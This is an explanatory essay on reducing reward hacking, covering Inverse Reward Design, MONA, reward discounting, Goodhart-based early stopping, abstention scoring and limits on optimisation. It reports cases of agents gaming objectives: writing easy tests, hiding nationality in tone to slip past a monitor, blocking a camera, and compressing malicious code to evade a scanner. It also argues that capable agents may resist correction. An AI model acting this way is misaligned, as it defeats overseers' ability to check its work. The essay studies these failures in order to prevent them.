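Designers can fix an objective whenever they find a flaw in it, and inoculation prompting can limit the damage from flaws they miss. They can also build a system that takes its objective less literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes down as evidence about what she wants, and interprets it in light of the situations she had in mind.

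"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, who builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps with grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava. She never considered lava, so her reward function gives it an arbitrary value.

Let $\tilde r$ be the reward Alice wrote, $r^*$ the one she intended, and $\tilde M$ the environment she tested in. The method assumes that she is likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour there:

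$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\left(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\left[r^*(\xi)\right]\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is the route that a robot following $\tilde r$ would take in $\tilde M$, and $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $r^*$. Alice's test maps contain no lava, so the robot would behave the same way on them whatever value she gave lava. The robot can therefore infer that her reward contains no information about lava.

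This uncertainty alone does not protect the robot. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, the direct route takes six steps and crosses one square of lava, and a detour takes ten steps. The robot assigns equal probability to the lava having a reward of −20, 0 or +20. The expected total is −6 for the direct route and −10 for the detour, so a robot that maximises expected reward walks into the lava. A robot that plans for the worst case compares −26 for the direct route with −10 for the detour, and takes the detour.

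In simulations, robots that combined this inference with worst-case planning entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. They also coped with a simple form of reward hacking. Two sensors had always agreed in training, but on lava one reported grass and the other reported the target. The cautious robots went to a target that both sensors recognised. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted all terrain into familiar types. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robots. It also made the cautious robots' inference harder, because they inferred from behaviour planned on terrain the classifier had already sorted.

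The method assumes that the stated reward works well in the situations the designer considered, so it doesn't help with a reward that already fails there. It also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. Worst-case planning would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer about uncertain cases will be important.

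A coding agent could apply the same reasoning to its tests. The designers probably chose them with ordinary repairs in mind, so passing them is little evidence that the designers would want a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The 2017 method would be hard to apply directly because its inference requires solving a planning problem, but an agent that can ask questions may not need the full calculation.

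### Discounting doubtful rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, lowers an action's score when estimates of its value disagree:

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\,\sigma_m + \beta\,\sigma_h)}$$

The agent keeps several estimates of each action's value. Their average is $\mu$ and their standard deviation is $\sigma_m$, while $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of different annotators' ratings. The constants set the strength of the discount, and in the experiments they make the score $\mu / (1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h)$. An action with an average estimate of 10 and both standard deviations at 2 scores 2. An action with an average estimate of 6 and both standard deviations at 0.25 scores 4, so the agent chooses it over the first.

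The method assumes that disagreement is greatest where the reward is most wrong. In Singha's main experiment, this is true by design, because the annotators are simulated and one gives much noisier ratings on "trap" squares, where the reward is misleadingly high, than elsewhere. On the largest grid, the discount reduced visits to traps by 93.6% compared with a standard algorithm.

It is less clear that the agent did its job. In one set of runs its true return was −4.0, which is better than an ordinary agent's −19.8 but still poor, since reaching the goal is worth 10. The paper reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true return in these runs, but the returns it gives, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1. Training with this method takes two to three times as much computation.

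Real annotators may all make the same mistake. If a false answer persuades all of them, $\sigma_h$ is zero and their ratings give no reason for a discount. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign that an objective is ambiguous, but a poor way to detect work that misleads everyone.

### Stopping before the proxy turns harmful

Designers who can put an upper limit on how wrong their proxy is can calculate a safe point to stop optimizing it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies this approach. Because reward is a weighted sum of action frequencies, as in Skalse and colleagues' theorem, the proxy and the true reward correspond to two directions in the space of those frequencies. A small change to the policy raises true reward if it points less than 90° away from the true reward's direction.

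If the two directions are at most $\theta$ apart, a change at an angle $\varphi$ from the proxy must raise true reward as long as

$$\varphi + \theta < 90^\circ$$

Early in training, a policy can often move almost straight towards higher proxy reward, so $\varphi$ is small. Later, limits on what is possible in its environment mean it can raise the proxy only by moving at a wider angle, so $\varphi$ grows. With $\theta = 30^\circ$, training should stop when $\varphi$ reaches 60°. At that angle, a step gains half as much proxy reward as a step of the same size straight along the proxy's direction.

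The rule protects against the worst true reward that the bound allows, so it can stop training well before the best point. The paper's experiments measure how much true reward this loses. Stopping early helps more where continued training would do more damage. The main difficulty is finding $\theta$. Designers have to compare the proxy with true value in at least some cases, and the guarantee no longer holds if the bound is too small. For an unverifiable objective, they would have to guess $\theta$.

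### Rewarding a step by its forecast value

An agent that works in several steps can use an early step to weaken a later check. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, that removes the reward for doing this, even if the overseer would never notice it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. In MONA, it gets credit only for its immediate reward $r_t$ and for $f_t$, an overseer's forecast of how much the step will help later:

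$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_H \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + f_t$$

For example, an agent might write tests for a program and then write the program. Suppose weak tests earn 0.8 and let the program score 1.0, while good tests earn 0.9 but the program then scores only 0.6. Ordinary training favours weak tests because it rewards the total, which is 1.8 for weak tests and 1.5 for good ones. MONA favours good tests because it rewards the test-writing step only for its own score. This works even if the overseer doesn't notice that weak tests inflate the program's score, as long as she doesn't rate them above good ones.

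Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. They rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its programs passed these tests but did badly on hidden, high-quality ones. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden ones. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had instructed the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

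In the second MONA experiment, the agent rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The agent with ordinary training learned to signal nationality through tone. In one case it described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. The MONA agent did about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

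The monitor probably did not cause the model's secrecy about nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed it only through tone. They think the model tended not to mention nationality even before training.

In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode once it detected this. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in, but the MONA agent did not. However, when forecasts were very inaccurate, an agent needed to look a few steps ahead to do the task well.

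MONA does not prevent tricks that take a single step. An agent could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, or tell users what they want to hear. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge accurately, because a persuasive but unsound step would still earn approval.

The method also gives up good strategies that nobody understands in advance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a brilliant move against Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer judging the move by forecasting its results would probably have penalised it. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for much more capable systems, whose plans people may be unable to evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they prefer better monitoring.

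### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Some work becomes easier to check with time. The diner whose AI system stole a reservation might hear about the break-in a week later and regret giving it a thumbs up. Farquhar and colleagues mention a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to show evaluators the simulated consequences of an AI's actions before they rate those actions. This should discourage flattery.

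But if reward depends on consequences, an agent can gain by influencing them. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan task by replacing the overseer's forecast with the result obtained when a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The agent learned to convey nationality to that copy, and the reward hacking returned. Rewarding late outcomes is therefore safest when the agent can't affect the evidence.

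Designers can also use late outcomes to assess their reviewers. Suppose 70% of sound research plans and 40% of unsound ones produce a clear answer within a year. If half of all plans are sound, a clear answer raises the probability that a plan was sound only from 50% to 64%. That is weak evidence for rewarding any one plan, but the outcomes of several hundred plans could show whether a reviewer approves sound plans more often than unsound ones, provided that someone also runs some of the plans she rejected.

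If there will never be a reliable way to check a plan, designers should avoid optimising hard. They can sample from a model that imitates experts, use a quantilizer, or pick the best of a few samples, and leave the decision to people. The drawback is that the plans will be little better than the experts' own.

### Letting a model say it doesn't know

Many tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a model with a 10% chance of being right still gains by guessing. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the objectives of language model training would produce errors even if the training data contained none. An evaluator can at least remove the reward for guessing by giving 0 for "I don't know" and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering earns on average

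$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6.

The rule works only if the evaluator can recognise wrong answers. If she accepts a fraction $m$ of them as right, the system benefits from answering at lower confidence, and once $m$ reaches the required confidence $t$, it benefits from answering at any confidence. Wen and colleagues measured an $m$ of 65% in one experiment after training. At that rate, a rule meant to require 75% confidence would require only 29%. For research plans, an evaluator could apply the rule to smaller factual questions, such as whether an earlier study used a control group.

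A reward for declining to answer can also be too high. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied reward schemes that give $b$ for a verdict nobody checks and $r$ for an answer that passes a check. In its experiment with school maths, the unchecked verdict was "I don't know". If a model gets 70% of its answers right and gets 1 point for each correct answer, it scores higher by never answering when "I don't know" is worth more than 0.7 points.

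They also asked models whether a program was correct. "Correct" always earned $b$, because tests can show that a program is wrong but can't prove it right. "Buggy" earned $r$ if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. If those inputs work with probability $p$, looking for a bug in a faulty program pays only when

$$p\,r > b$$

One model's inputs worked 73.5% of the time, so with $b = 1$, $r$ had to be above about 1.36. Across seven set-ups, no run above this threshold ended with the model giving the unchecked verdict almost every time. Some runs slightly below it also avoided this outcome, because the model got better at finding faults with practice.

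Raising $r$ much further caused the opposite error. When $pr$ was three times $b$, two models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. A designer who measured only how many bugs the models reported would have thought the higher reward was working.

### Should there be a general limit on optimisation?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue for limiting optimisation regardless of the task. They say training never produces a system that fully satisfies its objective, because models, data and training algorithms are imperfect. They also say the objective never fully captures what developers want. Because of these gaps, they think strong optimisation will plausibly stop improving results and start causing harm, at a point nobody can find in advance. A capable general-purpose agent would also have reasons to resist correction, since staying in operation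 helps with almost any goal. The result could be an irreversible loss of control.

The claim that imperfect objectives lead to serious harm has weaker support than the rest of the argument. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results depend on how often extreme errors occur and whether they coincide with bad outcomes, which nobody has measured for general-purpose agents. Skalse and colleagues' theorem shows that harmful changes exist, but not that training will find them. Developers also often don't need to know in advance when further optimization will start to reduce true value. If they can measure true value, they can optimize slightly past the peak and return to an earlier version.

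That reply fails if the harm is hidden or can't be undone, and the case for a limit is strong in those situations. Maier and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that could prevent their own correction. If such an agent goes past the peak even once, the mistake might be impossible to correct.

A uniform limit on optimisation would hold back progress on tasks whose results can be checked reliably. Training against a proof checker, for example, has produced advances in mathematics with little risk that a false proof passes. Exempting such tasks would not fully address Maier and colleagues' argument, though, because a model that improves at proofs may become more capable at other things too. A limit also needs a unit of measurement, and KL divergence isn't a good way to compare optimisation across training methods. A more practical rule might be to increase optimisation only while independent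 checks continue to confirm a benefit, with a much wider safety margin for agents whose mistakes people couldn't reverse.

### The bug fix and the research plan

In the data-loss example, the objective is wrong because an incomplete repair can pass the tests. Suppose the program loses data if it crashes while saving. The designers can add tests that interrupt a save at many points and check the data afterwards. They should hide some of these tests from the agent. They should also let the agent report a conflict between the tests and the bug report.

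Even then, the repair may only hide the problem. *The Verification Horizon* notes that a superficial workaround can pass the same tests as a structural repair. An experienced programmer should read a sample of the repairs. With these precautions, designers can reasonably train hard or choose among many attempts, as long as fresh tests keep confirming the improvement.

For the research plan, the objective is right but the check fails, because reviewers approve unsound plans. Designers can have the agent divide the plan into claims that a reviewer can judge one at a time, and a critic or a debate may help the reviewer find the weak ones. They can base the reward on the reviewer's forecast made before anyone runs the study, and let the agent say that it can't tell whether a method would work. They should choose from only a few plans and keep a person responsible for the decision.

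Applying either set of remedies to the other task can make things worse.

| Design choice | Bug fix | Research plan |
|---|---|---|
| Add scored criteria | Catches more faulty repairs | Rewards plans that only look complete |
| Choose from many attempts | Helps while fresh tests confirm the gain | Favours plans that persuade reviewers |
| Reward a forecast, not the result | Replaces accurate test results with a guess | Removes the reward for influencing the result |
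| Lower the score where reviewers disagree | Avoids doubtful repairs | Favours conventional plans and shared mistakes |

The Qwen Team greatly reduced detected cheating by penalising runs that its monitor flagged, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that training against a monitor can also teach an agent to avoid detection. For example, an agent that sends out malicious code might learn to compress it so that a scanner no longer recognises it. Designers would then no longer see the fault in the objective. They can reduce this risk by keeping a second monitor, or a team of human auditors, out of training and comparing its findings with the training monitor's.

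Many tasks also need both kinds of remedy. For example, tests can check an agent's bug fix, but not its claim that it looked for similar bugs elsewhere and found none. If users reward that claim whenever the tests pass, training will encourage the agent to make the claim whether or not it looked. Designers would do better to reward the fix based on its tests, and to reward the claim only when the search appears in the agent's log.
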